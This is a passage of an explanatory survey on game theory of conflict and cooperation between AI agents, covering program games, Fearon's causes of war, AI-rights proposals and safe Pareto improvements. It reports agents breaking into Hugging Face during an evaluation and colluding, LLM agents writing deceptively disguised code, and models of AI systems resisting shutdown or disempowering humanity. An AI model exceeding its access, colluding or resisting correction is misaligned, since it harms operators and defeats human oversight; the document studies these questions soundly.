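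One game was the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In the other, the Coin Game, two players move around a small grid that contains a red coin and a blue coin. A player earns a point for taking either coin, but taking the other player's colour also makes that player lose two points. Players cooperate by leaving each other's coins alone.

All three types generally did best against cooperative agents. The deceptive agents exploited cooperative ones to some degree but did not substantially outscore their opponents overall. One deceptive agent in the Coin Game planned a program that would predict its opponent's next move but look like a simple rule for chasing coins. Anyone could read the code, but a hurried reader might have missed what it did.

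Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the average scores to calculate how a mixed population would change if successful types became more common. In the Coin Game, the plain score-maximisers took over whatever the starting mix. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a fully cooperative population and a fully deceptive one were both stable, so the outcome depended on the starting mix. They suggest that cooperation did better in the Prisoner's Dilemma because tit for tat is easy to write, whereas the Coin Game also requires spatial planning.

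They describe these results as approximate program equilibria, but the calculation compared only three types of agent and did not search for other programs that might beat them. Much of the cooperation may also have depended little on agents reading each other's code. The programs inspected their opponents most in the first round and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents dropped most of the code analysis and wrote simple programs that responded to earlier moves. Because each game had ten moves, these programs could rely on ordinary reciprocity, which the one-shot theory rules out.

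In a separate test closer to the theory, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner asked two DeepSeek-V3 agents to independently write programs that would cooperate with similar programs. Over ten runs of 20 moves each, the programs cooperated 85.5% of the time, even though the agents had not agreed to use the same text, which Tennenholtz's exact-copy program requires. But the instructions suggested how to compare code and offered tit for tat as a fallback, so the result shows that a model can carry out the idea when somebody explains it.

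In all these games, only the Python programs were transparent. Nobody inspected the weights of Kimi-K2 or DeepSeek-V3, and an opponent could not learn from a program what the model behind it would write next. Results about readable programs can apply to an opaque system that lets such a program make its decision, but only if the system cannot replace or bypass the program. That depends on how people deploy the system, which an opponent cannot learn from reading the code.

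### Agents that cooperated without instructions

In August 2026, OpenAI and the AI evaluation organisation METR published reports on a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. Duclaux and colleagues, who cite both reports, point out that the agents worked together and that some ended their own runs to obtain information for others, which looks irrational for the individual agent. This resembles cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma only if each agent valued its own run more than the common result, and nobody knows the agents' payoffs. The agents might have reasoned that similar agents would act alike, or training might have given them a shared goal or a habit of teamwork. Because they could share information, they may also have expected help in return. All of these explanations fit what happened. Distinguishing them would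 take experiments that change one condition at a time, such as whether the agents share a model or can exchange messages.

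## Why rational agents may still fight: hidden information and promises that cannot bind

In the models of programs that read each other, each player knows what the other stands to gain or lose. This leaves out a common source of conflict, since one side in a real dispute may not know how strong the other is or how much it would sacrifice to win. Even two sides that know everything about each other may fail to make peace if neither can trust the other to keep a promise.

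Political scientists have studied both problems in wars between states. Suppose two states dispute a pie of 100, each has an even chance of winning a war, and fighting would cost each 10. War is then worth 50 − 10 = 40 to each, so both would prefer any split that gives each more than 40. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational leaders would fail to agree on such a split. He argued that most of the usual explanations don't answer this. For example, a leader's expectation that a war will bring more than it costs doesn't explain the war, because a settlement that reflected its likely result would bring the same benefits without the costs.

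More generally, if A wins with probability p, war is worth 100p − 10 to A and 100(1 − p) − 10 to B. Both prefer peace whenever A's share of the pie is between 100p − 10 and 100p + 10. The width of this bargaining range equals the two sides' combined costs. Fearon's proof that the range exists assumes that neither side likes to gamble with the stakes and that they can divide the pie in any proportion.

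Fearon concluded that essentially two things can keep rational states from reaching a deal in this range. They may have private information about their strength or resolve that they have reason to misrepresent, or they may be unable to commit to keeping the deal. He also considered disputes over goods that cannot be divided, but found this explanation less convincing. In their 2022 series of posts *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni applied these ideas to artificial general intelligences (AGIs), meaning AI systems with broadly human abilities or better. They added miscoordination to the list, because Fearon had assumed that rational states would find an efficient equilibrium whenever one existed.

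### An opponent of unknown strength

In the next example, war again lowers each side's payoff by 10. A would win with probability 0.8 if B is weak and 0.4 if B is strong. B knows its own strength, but A knows only that B is weak with probability 0.7.

| | Value of war to A | Value of war to B | Shares for B that both prefer to war |
|---|---|---|---|
| B is weak | 70 | 10 | Between 10 and 30 |
| B is strong | 30 | 50 | Between 50 and 70 |

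A makes one offer, and B either accepts it or goes to war. A weak B accepts 10 or more, and a strong B accepts 50 or more. If A offers 10, it keeps 90 when B is weak and gets an average of 30 from war when B is strong, so its expected payoff is 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 30 = 72. If A offers 50, B always accepts and A keeps 50. So A does better by offering 10, even though this brings a 30% risk of war. Offers between 10 and 50 don't help, because a strong B still refuses them and a weak B would have settled for less.

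If A thinks B is weak with probability w, offering 10 is worth 90w + 30(1 − w), or 30 + 60w, to A. This is more than the 50 A would keep by offering 50 when w is above 1/3. Below that, A makes the safe offer of 50 and there is no war.

A has made no mistake by offering 10, even if war follows. But war destroys 20, so the two sides together lose 6 on average from A's gamble. When B is strong, a deal that gave B 55 and A 45 would leave both better off than fighting.

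B could tell A that it is strong, but a weak B would make the same claim, because being believed would raise its share from 10 to 50. Fearon proved a similar result for a model in which A doesn't know how costly B would find a war. If announcements cost nothing and A doesn't choose its demand at random, A makes the same demand whatever B announces. He thought this result helped explain the outbreak of the First World War. In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect, because German leaders knew Russia had a reason to sound tough whether or not it would fight.

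Actions can be more convincing than words if a weak state would hesitate to take them. Mobilising troops is one example, but it makes war more likely, so a state may have to risk war to show that it is willing to fight.

A state may also have to hide its strength because revealing it would reduce it. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while Japan's chief of staff gave his country about a 50 percent chance if it attacked immediately. Japan had much better intelligence about the forces on both sides. If Russia had known what Japan knew, it might have offered better terms. But Russia had no reason to believe a mere claim about the quality of Japan's army, and revealing Japan's war plan would have made it less likely to work.

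Fearon attributed rational states' disagreements about who would win a war to private information, because rational agents with the same information should reach the same estimate. Yet he suspected that limits on reasoning often mattered more in practice. If hidden information caused these disagreements, leaders should sometimes take an opponent's refusal to back down as a sign that their own chances of winning were lower, but he knew of no clear case in which a leader had done so.

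Both explanations may apply to AI systems. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* argues that information failures are especially likely between people and AIs, because AI systems are hard to interpret and their capabilities are hard to measure. It adds that people and AIs may analyse the same information differently, so they might still disagree after sharing all of it.

### When both sides know everything

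Two sides with no secrets can still fight if the balance of power is about to change. Suppose A and B have a pie of 100 to divide this year and another next year. The winner of a war takes every pie from then on, and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 10. B would win a war with probability 0.7 this year, but 0.3 next year.

If B attacks now, it can expect 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130. If it waits, A will offer it only 20 next year, because war will then be worth only 0.3 × 100 − 10 = 20 to B. Even if A gives B the whole of this year's pie, B gets only 120 over the two years, so it attacks.

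Both A and B would prefer a deal in which B got all of this year's pie and 35 next year. B would then get 135 and A 65, compared with 130 and 50 from an immediate war. But next year, A will have no reason to hand over 35 if 20 is enough to prevent a war. B knows this and attacks now to avoid a bad peace, even though it does not fear that A will attack later. A could avoid this by limiting its own growth, which Fearon noted can be in a rising state's interest if it prevents an attack.

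The advantage of striking first can also rule out every stable deal. Suppose A and B are dividing 100, war would cost each of them 10, and A would win with probability 0.65 if it attacked first and 0.4 if B did. Attacking first is then worth 55 to A and 50 to B. No division of 100 gives both sides that much, so at least one of them always has a reason to attack. In Fearon's model, this happens whenever the gap between the two probabilities, here 25 percentage points, is larger than the combined costs of war, here 20% of the total. He doubted that this had often caused wars by itself, since European leaders in 1914 had lived at peace for years with the same weapons. But a smaller advantage still narrows the bargaining range and makes other problems harder to solve.

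Some concessions change the balance of power. In 1939, Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few small islands that Stalin apparently considered vital to the defence of Leningrad, partly because it feared he would use them to demand more. The two countries then fought a war that both had wanted to avoid.

These problems could be severe for AI because its capabilities may grow quickly and in jumps. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's analysis to states racing to build superintelligence. It argues that hidden information, and especially the inability to commit, create a significant risk that one state will attack a rival before the rival succeeds.

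Indivisible goods may also lead to war. Suppose A and B both want a holy site worth 100, and each has an even chance of winning it in a war that costs each side 10. War is worth 40 to each, and a coin toss for the site is worth 50, so both prefer the toss. But whoever loses the toss gets nothing by accepting the result and 40 by fighting. Powell (2006) argued that such cases are commitment problems, because the coin toss would work if the loser could bind itself to accept the outcome. Fearon pointed out that states can often pay each other or take turns, which makes truly indivisible disputes rare.

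### Is the list complete?

In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni claim that expected-utility maximisers can reach an inefficient outcome only through one of the causes in their taxonomy or a few implausible edge cases. They start with games in which the players know all the payoffs. Kalai and colleagues proved a folk theorem for such games in 2010. If the players can make commitments that depend on one another's commitments, and can randomise together, they can reach in equilibrium any efficient outcome that gives each more than it could guarantee itself. So if every equilibrium of a game is inefficient, the players must lack either one of these abilities or some information.

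That leaves cases where an efficient equilibrium exists but the players don't reach it. They may each play a strategy from a different equilibrium, as when both drivers in Chicken expect the other to swerve. Incompatible commitments, which agents might make in a commitment race, are another example of this mismatch. Clifton and colleagues mention two other possibilities but consider them unlikely. The players might settle on an inefficient equilibrium together, or one might refuse to cooperate because it fears that its opponent punishes cooperators.

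Clifton and colleagues describe this argument as informal, and its weakest part is that it sets aside cases where agents settle on a bad equilibrium. No theorem rules these cases out, and they are not obviously rare. Mutual defection is an equilibrium even between programs that can read each other, and the small neural networks without pretraining settled on it. The causes of conflict are also not sharply separated. Clifton and colleagues treat the holy site as a commitment problem in their main text but list indivisibility separately in the appendix. They add in a footnote that if rational agents do fight over something indivisible, the fight isn't inefficient for them.

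The taxonomy covers only conflicts that leave the agents themselves worse off. An agent that wants to harm its opponent as much as possible might prefer war to every settlement. Clifton and colleagues think that such extreme preferences are unlikely, but milder spite also makes war more likely by shrinking the bargaining range. In the examples above, the range would shrink from 20 units to about 13 if B lost half a unit of satisfaction for every unit that A has, because the damage war does to A would partly make up for B's own losses. Training could produce such spite by rewarding agents for doing better than their opponents, since an agent can improve its rank by harming a rival.

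### Letting copies inspect each other

An AI system might be able to prove its strength in ways that a state cannot, for instance by letting an opponent examine a copy of it. In the example with a weak or strong B, suppose B can prove that it is strong, and A can commit to giving 52 to any B that does so and 12 to any other. A strong B gains 2 by providing proof. A weak B cannot provide it, but also gets 2 more than before. A's average rises from 72 to 0.7 × 88 + 0.3 × 48 = 76, and there is never a war.

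Economists have shown that when players can prove their private information, they often end up revealing all of it. The strongest players reveal their strength so that nobody mistakes them for weaker ones. The next strongest then have nothing to gain by staying silent, and so on down the scale. Economists call this unravelling.

Unravelling can fail if the proof also reveals something dangerous. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes a country with a secret weak point in one of two places. Inspectors who came to assess its army would also find out where the weak point was. Suppose A, in the current example, can make a sneak attack on one of the two places. If A guesses correctly, it gains 5 and B loses 15, but if it guesses wrong, it loses 8. When A doesn't know where the weak point is, it would lose 1.5 on average by guessing,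 so it doesn't attack. But if a strong B lets the inspectors in, A will attack the right place. B then gets 52 − 15 = 37, less than the 50 it can expect from war, so it refuses the inspection and fights.

DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this by making disclosure conditional. Each player submits a device that examines the other players' devices, then decides what to reveal and how to act. B's device could reveal B's strength and weak point only if A's device will offer 52 and not exploit the weak point. If A submits any other device, B's device reveals nothing and punishes A.

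They proved a folk theorem for such devices. In equilibrium, the players can reach any feasible payoffs that give each player at least what it could expect if the others tried to punish it without revealing their private information to it. An efficient equilibrium therefore always exists, however much private information the players start with.

Commitment alone would not prevent war in this example. If A cannot check what B tells it, a deal that always avoids war must give a weak B and a strong B the same share, because otherwise the type offered less would pretend to be the other. That share must be at least 50, or a strong B will refuse. But A would never accept such a deal, because it would get less than the average of 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 30 = 58 it can get by always fighting.

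DiGiovanni and Clifton also wrote a program that could serve as one of these devices. It extends Oesterheld's ε-grounded program. It reveals its information and keeps to the agreed deal if simulations show the other programs doing the same. Like the original, it has a small probability of cooperating without fully checking the others, so other players can exploit it slightly. If the highest payoff in the game is 100 and this probability is 1%, a player can gain at most about 2 by switching to another program.

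A program that shares its code may reveal private information before it has decided whether to disclose it. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that each agent put a copy of itself in a secure box, where the copies can inspect each other but cannot act on the outside world. The copies would report only what their programs had agreed to reveal. If one tried to send out anything else, the box would delete its contents.

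### Why the escape may not be available

DiGiovanni and Clifton present their result as an ideal standard, and acknowledge that no current AI system or human institution has the abilities it requires. An agent would have to show that the code it shared controlled its behaviour. Neural networks trained separately might not be able to understand each other's commitments unless their developers had planned for this. The agents could also clash over which of many efficient deals was fair. DiGiovanni and Clifton cite a 2017 experiment by Lewis and colleagues, in which an agent trained by reinforcement learning to negotiate under private information failed to reach agreement with people more often than an agent trained to imitate people did.

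Clifton and colleagues worry that early AGIs could start destructive conflicts before they are able to examine an opponent's workings or design more transparent successors. Even an AGI that knew how to build such a successor might put it off, because the work would take time and resources, and a rival could get ahead in the meantime.

Some information may take too many resources to disclose. A very complex system's willingness to fight may depend on so many factors that it can be learned only by running resource-intensive simulations of what the system would do in different situations. It may also be hard to verify that these simulations use the system's actual private information.

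Partial progress could even make matters worse. Clifton and colleagues argue that if threats become more credible, agents may make and carry out more of them. They base this partly on unpublished modelling at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which outsiders cannot check. But Ellingsen and Miettinen's published model similarly finds that making attempts to commit more reliable makes conflict more likely, as long as those attempts reduce an agent's payoff only slightly and sometimes fail. A commitment to keep the peace and a commitment to carry out a threat may rely on the same technology, so a designer who improves one may also improve the other.

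Even with better disclosure and stronger commitments, agents can still miscoordinate, because they may have to choose their commitments before they know what others have chosen. Clifton and colleagues suggest fallback agreements for settling clashes between commitments, and work on safe Pareto improvements develops this idea further.

### Humans and AIs in a Prisoner's Dilemma

Salib and Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that people and AIs might fight each other because they cannot make binding promises. They consider AI systems that have goals people don't share, can anticipate what people will do, and have roughly human-level power. Each side can attack the other or ignore it. A human attack means shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking complete control of it. An AI attack means permanently disempowering or destroying humanity. In each cell below, the AI's payoff comes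 first.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI ignores | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Salib and Goldstein assume that an attacker can gain by seizing resources the other side would have used, but that attacks destroy some of those resources. They also assume that attacking is better than defending and that mutual attacks are the most destructive. If the other side is peaceful, each side gets 5,000 by attacking instead of 3,000. If the other side attacks, it gets 1,000 by attacking instead of 0. The only equilibrium is for both to attack, although both would do better if neither did. This result depends on the order of the payoffs, not their exact values.

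Threatening to punish an AI for harming people wouldn't help, because it already expects people to shut it down if they can. Salib and Goldstein therefore consider giving AIs rights. A right not to be deleted or reprogrammed could in principle prevent war. If the law guarantees an obedient AI a payoff of 1,500 even when humans exploit it, and leaves the humans 3,500, the AI does better by obeying than by fighting, which would give it 1,000. Humans also prefer the 3,500 to the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone.

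This peace is fragile because whatever the AI gains comes from humans, who would be tempted to take it back. The peace also depends on the exact payoffs. If a successful attack on a peaceful opponent were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans could not give the AI the 1,000 it needs and still keep the 3,000 they need to accept peace. And if humans expected AIs to become more powerful, they might prefer to attack while they still had the advantage, as B does in the two-year example.

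Salib and Goldstein propose instead letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. A contract not to attack would be useless, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it. But courts could enforce small contracts. For example, an AI might develop a vaccine in return for computing time to use for its own purposes.

In their model of a single sale, a buyer and a seller get 3 each if both keep their word and 1 each if neither does. Without a contract, a player who cheats an honest partner gets 5 and the partner gets 0, so this too is a Prisoner's Dilemma. With a contract, the victim can sue, and both get 2. Each player then does best by keeping their word, whatever the other does.

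Each trade is worth only 3, compared with 5,000 for a successful attack, but trade can continue indefinitely, whereas a successful attack ends it. Salib and Goldstein therefore argue that all future trade together can be worth more than attacking. With their numbers, this requires great patience. If each player values the next trade at γ times the present one, endless trade is worth 3/(1 − γ), which exceeds 5,000 only if γ is above 0.9994. Larger or more frequent trades would require less patience.

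Even when trade is very valuable, attacking is still the best response to an attack, so mutual attack remains an equilibrium and each side has to judge how likely the other is to be peaceful. Suppose endless trade is worth 6,000 to each side, and a peaceful side that is attacked gets nothing. If the other side is peaceful with probability t, peace is worth 6,000t and attacking is worth 5,000t + 1,000(1 − t). Peace is better only if t is above one half. If trade is worth 14,000, peace is better whenever t is above one tenth. The right to make contracts can thus turn a commitment problem into a coordination problem, which is easier to solve but can still end in war.

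### Would trade be worth more than victory?

Fearon was much less hopeful about repetition in a case that looks similar. He imagined two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but who both prefer peace to a gunfight. Even if they expect to meet often, neither can rely on punishing a betrayal later, because the victim may be dead. Trade helps for a different reason: killing a partner ends the trade. This works only if the partner is worth more to the attacker alive than everything the attacker could take.

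Salib and Goldstein's model favours peace on this point because the gains from trade recur, while the spoils of war arrive once. In Fearon's model of shifting power, the winner instead gets the whole pie in every later period. If an AI could earn 5 per round from captured resources but only 3 from trade, more rounds would make victory even more attractive. Salib and Goldstein would have to reply that trade creates new wealth, which could eventually far exceed anything an attacker could seize today. Whether it does depends on how much people can still contribute.

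Salib and Goldstein use the economic principle of comparative advantage to argue that even an AI that is better than people at everything can gain by trading with them. Suppose an AI can design 100 machine parts or inspect 50 machines in an hour, while a person can design 1 part or inspect 2 machines. In the time it takes to inspect one machine, the AI could design two parts, but the person could design only half a part. Both gain if the AI trades one design for each inspection.

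This shows that some trade is worthwhile, but not that it is worth more than the land, energy and computers that people use. Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal stops working above some level of AI power, because an AI that could easily destroy humanity might not need people or have anything to fear from attacking them. They expect the proposal to work across a wide middle range of power, and think comparative advantage will keep AIs in that range longer than many people assume.

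Some goals may also be impossible to satisfy through trade. Salib and Goldstein point out that an AI needs computing power to pursue any goal, and that people currently own all the computers, so even an AI with a very strange goal has something to buy. This argument works best for goals that an AI can advance a little at a time. An AI that wanted people to disappear could not buy that from them. An AI that cared only about controlling everything would gain little from slowly accumulating computing time, so it might prefer even a small chance of total victory to a long and profitable peace.

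## Safe Pareto improvements: limiting the damage when demands clash

Inspections, enforceable contracts and conditional commitments help two parties reach a deal, but some researchers have studied how the parties could also prepare for not reaching one. The parties would agree in advance that if their demands clash, something less destructive than the usual conflict will happen. They would then bargain exactly as they would have without that agreement. For example, two countries about to fight over a territory could instead hold a lottery in which each has the same chance of winning as it would have had in the war. Neither would have to lower its demands or accept the other's idea of a fair split.

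According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed an early form of this idea in unpublished work in 2016. He and Conitzer later developed a general theory of what they called safe Pareto improvements (SPIs). An SPI is a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were.

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, define SPIs for program games. Let p be a pair of programs and Uᵢ(p) the payoff that player i gets from it. A transformation f replaces each program with a modified version. It is an SPI if

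Uᵢ(f(p)) ≥ Uᵢ(p) for both players and every pair p,

and if at least one player does strictly better for some p. The improvement is "safe" because it holds for every pair, so nobody has to predict how the agents would have bargained.

Safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) can help when agents disagree about what would happen without an agreement. In Chicken, two drivers who each expect the other to swerve would both reject a coin toss to decide who yields, because each expects a payoff of 1 from playing without it and 0 from the toss. They could still both accept an SPI, because it would benefit them whoever was right.

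### The Demand Game

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) studies principals who send delegates to play a game for them. In its main example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert that contains oil. Each country appoints a delegate because it trusts the delegate's judgment more than its own. Each delegate can demand the desert or refrain, either with or without an army. The paper's table lists Aliceland's payoff first.

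| | Demand, army | Refrain, army | Demand, no army | Refrain, no army |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand, army | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Refrain, army | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Demand, no army | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Refrain, no army | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Going without an army is strictly dominated, so both delegates raise one. The remaining game is a version of Chicken in which war follows if both make demands.

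The countries can agree to forbid their delegates from raising armies and to have them treat a clash of unarmed demands as if it were war, worth −3 to each side. The clash actually gives each country 1. The delegates face the same choice as before, but war cannot happen.

| What the delegates do | Countries' payoffs by default | Countries' payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
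| Only Aliceland's demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia's demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both refrain | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The argument makes two assumptions about the delegates. First, they never play strictly dominated actions, and removing such actions from a game does not change how they play it. Second, they play isomorphic games in the same way. Two games are isomorphic if they differ only in the names of the actions and the scale used for each player's payoffs.

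If the delegates played the mixed equilibrium, each would demand the desert one time in four. Without the agreement, war would break out one time in 16 and each country would average 0.75. The agreement raises that average to 1. But the countries don't need to know how often the delegates would demand the desert, because the agreement never makes either country worse off.

The delegates must treat the clash as worth −3 for the agreement to be safe. If they used its true value of 1, each would do better by demanding, regardless of what the other did. Both would then always demand, and each country would get 1. A country whose delegate would otherwise have won the desert would get 1 instead of 2.

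Each country's instruction must also depend on the other's, or one could send an army against an unarmed opponent. Both can use the instruction to apply the agreement if the other country's instruction is identical, and otherwise to demand the desert with an army. A country that deviates then gets at most 0. Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that any SPI can be the outcome of a program equilibrium in this way, provided the default gives each player at least its threat point.

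The safety requirement excludes some attractive deals. Suppose the default gives one player 4 and the other 0, with each equally likely to win. A guaranteed payoff of 3 each would raise each player's expected payoff from 2 to 3, but it is not an SPI because the player who would have won 4 gets only 3.

### Surrogate goals

An AI system might be able to redirect threats by changing its own goals, or those of a successor. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann (2017) suggested giving an agent an extra goal, such as preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere of a particular size. If the agent takes threats to make the sphere as seriously as threats against its original goals, a blackmailer can threaten to make the sphere instead. If the blackmailer then carries out the threat, the only result is a harmless platinum sphere.

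Suppose Bob demands 20 from Alice and threatens to destroy something she values at 100, which would cost him 5. Alice gives in 60% of the time. Bob earns 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 5 = 10 on average, and Alice loses 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 100 = 52. Now suppose making the sphere would cost Bob only 4, and Alice is just as likely to give in to that threat. Bob would then earn 10.4 on average, so he prefers to threaten to make the sphere. Judged by her original goals, Alice loses only the 12 that she pays him on average.

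Alice still loses resources to extortion. Baumann intended surrogate goals to address only the harm from threats that blackmailers carry out, and thought people could combine them with other defences.

Alice also has to respond to both kinds of threat in almost the same way. If she gave in to the sphere threat only half the time, Bob would earn 8 from it and would go back to threatening what she really values. If she gave in 70% of the time, he would earn 12.8, and threatening her would become more profitable than before. The Center on Long-Term Risk calls a policy with the right balance "concession-equivalent". An agent can adopt such a policy without changing its goals, if it can convince others that it will follow the policy.

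Private information makes this balance harder to find. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) considers a threatener who alone knows how much they would lose by carrying out each threat, for example through damage to their reputation. In the example above, suppose Bob would lose either 4 or 12 by making the sphere, and Alice doesn't know which. If he would lose 12, she must give in to the sphere threat about 69% of the time before Bob prefers that threat. But if he would lose only 4, the same policy earns him about 12.5, so he has more reason to threaten her than he did originally.

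### Renegotiation programs

DiGiovanni and colleagues build SPIs from programs that can renegotiate. Each program has a default way of bargaining, which it uses against any opponent that does not renegotiate. If both programs can renegotiate, each computes the outcome they would reach by following their defaults. If that outcome is inefficient and both propose the same improvement, they carry it out. Otherwise, they follow their defaults.

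The Center on Long-Term Risk gives an example in which agents A and B negotiate over which values to give a successor system. A demands a 50% share for its own values. B demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if A refuses. The demands add up to 130%, so B triggers the device.

With renegotiation programs, A still demands 50% and B still demands 80%. But if the demands clash, each proposes that both sides try to take over without using doomsday devices. The proposals match, so a struggle for control replaces the doomsday device. Suppose each percentage point is worth 1 to the agent that gets it, the device is worth −100 to each agent, and the struggle is worth 20 to each on average. Renegotiation then raises each agent's payoff from −100 to 20. If only one agent uses a renegotiation program, the device still goes off.

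In a milder version, the agents could simulate a war and accept its result, much as armies once settled battles by single combat. Like the coin toss for a holy site, this works only if the loser cannot go back on the result.

### Why an agent might refuse

An SPI leaves everyone at least as well off if all the agents adopt it and bargain as they would have without it. Each agent still has to decide whether to adopt it. In the doomsday example, A might fear that B will raise its demand from 80% to 95% once a clash is less dangerous. A could guard against this by renegotiating only if it can verify that B would have made the same demand without the option to renegotiate. But B might refuse to renegotiate and bargain harder against any agent that offers to, perhaps because it takes the offer as a sign of weakness.

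The agents may also want different improvements. Suppose A proposes the struggle for control, while B proposes giving 65% to B and 35% to A. If the struggle would give A 40 on average and B 10, each prefers its own proposal. The proposals don't match, so B triggers the device. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the SPI selection problem, and it recreates the original bargaining problem one step later.

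Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that a player can still benefit by accepting whatever safe Pareto improvement (SPI) the other player demands, as long as no further safe improvement is possible. In games like the Demand Game, any such SPI avoids war, so even the more accommodating player gains. Two accommodating players would still need a rule for choosing between SPIs, but Oesterheld and Conitzer expect this to be a smaller problem.

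### A guaranteed minimum

DiGiovanni and colleagues partly solve the selection problem. They illustrate their solution with two AI assistants scheduling a meeting for their principals, who meet only if both assistants choose the same slot.

| Both choose | Player 1's payoff | Player 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Slot 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Different slots | 0 | 0 |

Programs that can read each other may still fail to agree. Each player might expect the other to submit a program that asks for its own favourite slot but gives in to a program that never yields. The best response to that belief is to submit a program that never yields. If both players do this, both are wrong about the other, and the meeting doesn't happen because neither program yields.

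An outcome is on the Pareto frontier if no available alternative would make one player better off without making the other worse off. Here, the frontier includes slots 1 and 2, and each player's lowest payoff on it is 1. The pair of lowest payoffs, in this game (1, 1), is called the Pareto meet minimum. The players can reach it by choosing slot 3.

To reach at least this minimum, DiGiovanni and colleagues have each program list the improvements it would accept, and this list can depend on the other program. If the two lists overlap, a fixed rule chooses an outcome from the overlap that can't be made better for one player without making it worse for the other. If they don't overlap, the programs follow their defaults.

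Suppose player 1 would accept only slot 1, and player 2 only slot 2. Player 1 can add slot 3 to its list at little risk. Player 2 gets a payoff of 1 from slot 3, the same as from accepting slot 1, so the offer gives it no reason to hold out. If player 1 offered a coin toss between slots 1 and 2 instead, player 2's expected payoff would be 2, which would give it a reason to refuse slot 1. Player 1's list can depend on player 2's program, so player 1 can also leave out slot 3 when player 2 would accept slot 1.

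The same reasoning applies to player 2. If both add slot 3, they each get 1 instead of 0. DiGiovanni and colleagues proved a general version of this result. Under certain assumptions about the players' beliefs, any program that might leave a player below the Pareto meet minimum has a modified version that the player likes at least as much. If both players use the modified versions, each gets at least its minimum. The argument also assumes that a player who is indifferent between the two versions chooses the one that offers more chances to agree.

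They also showed that this argument cannot guarantee more than the minimum. The guarantee is most useful when conflict is worse than complete surrender. If two players can divide a pie in any way they like, each one's worst outcome on the frontier is to get nothing, which is no better than a disagreement in which both get nothing. In the doomsday example, however, the guarantee raises a player's payoff from −100 to 0.

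### The assumptions behind the guarantee

In DiGiovanni and colleagues' model, the players choose their programs simultaneously and independently, but a real agent might announce its commitment early to influence the other side. The Center on Long-Term Risk reports unpublished work suggesting that the core argument does not depend on simultaneous choice, though its researchers still have to check this.

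Each player must also be certain that the other won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate. The argument for this assumption is that if A offers a fallback only to opponents that don't bargain harder because of the offer, B loses the fallback by bargaining harder. But B might base its demands on something cruder than A's exact program, such as whether A uses SPIs at all. The Center on Long-Term Risk also says the published program needs reworking because its unconditional offer invites exploitation.

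Finally, each program must be able to verify what the other would have done in situations that never arise. Otherwise, A could not tell whether B's demand of 80% was its original demand or a response to A's offer. This requires more than knowing what B will actually do. The Center on Long-Term Risk is considering whether surrogate goals could avoid this requirement. An agent with a surrogate goal might only have to show that its goals had changed and that it had full control of the bargaining.

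### Would the demands stay the same?

Even if these assumptions hold, a fallback may change the demands that agents choose. This is a form of moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when someone or something else limits the losses.

The effect can cancel out the benefit. In the earlier pie game with a demand of 80, the players clashed 36% of the time and averaged 32 each. Suppose they agree on a fallback that gives each player 20 after a clash instead of nothing. This reduces the waste from a clash to 60, and 20 is the least that either player can get in an efficient outcome of that game. If they lock in their demands as often as before, each averages 32 + 0.36 × 20 = 39.2.

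But the fallback also removes the penalty for locking in. Against an opponent who locks in, a player now gets 20 whether it locks in or waits. Against an opponent who waits, it gets 80 by locking in and only 50 by waiting. In the symmetric equilibrium, both players therefore always lock in and get 20 each, less than the 32 they averaged without a fallback. The agreement still meets the guaranteed minimum and the definition of an SPI, which compares the same strategies with and without the fallback.

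Vojtěch Kovařík has argued that the framing of SPIs is unrealistic for a related reason. The theory takes as given how the delegates bargain, but principals who know that an SPI will be available may choose more aggressive delegates. One reply is that people choosing a lawyer often hire their usual one, and may find it hard to tell which lawyers are most aggressive. This reply is less reassuring for AI developers, who shape their systems over many years. Oesterheld has said it would be a problem if people trained their AI systems differently because they expected to use surrogate goals later.

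The Center on Long-Term Risk's research agenda of April 2026 gives two conditions that might rule out this kind of change. Participation independence means that an agent makes the same demands as it would if the other side had not joined the SPI. Foreknowledge independence means that it makes the same demands as it would if it had known beforehand that the other side would not join. In the pie game, some players might always lock in because they expect a fallback. They satisfy participation independence if they would lock in whether or not the other player joined. But they violate foreknowledge independence, because they would have locked in only 60% of the time without any prospect of a fallback.

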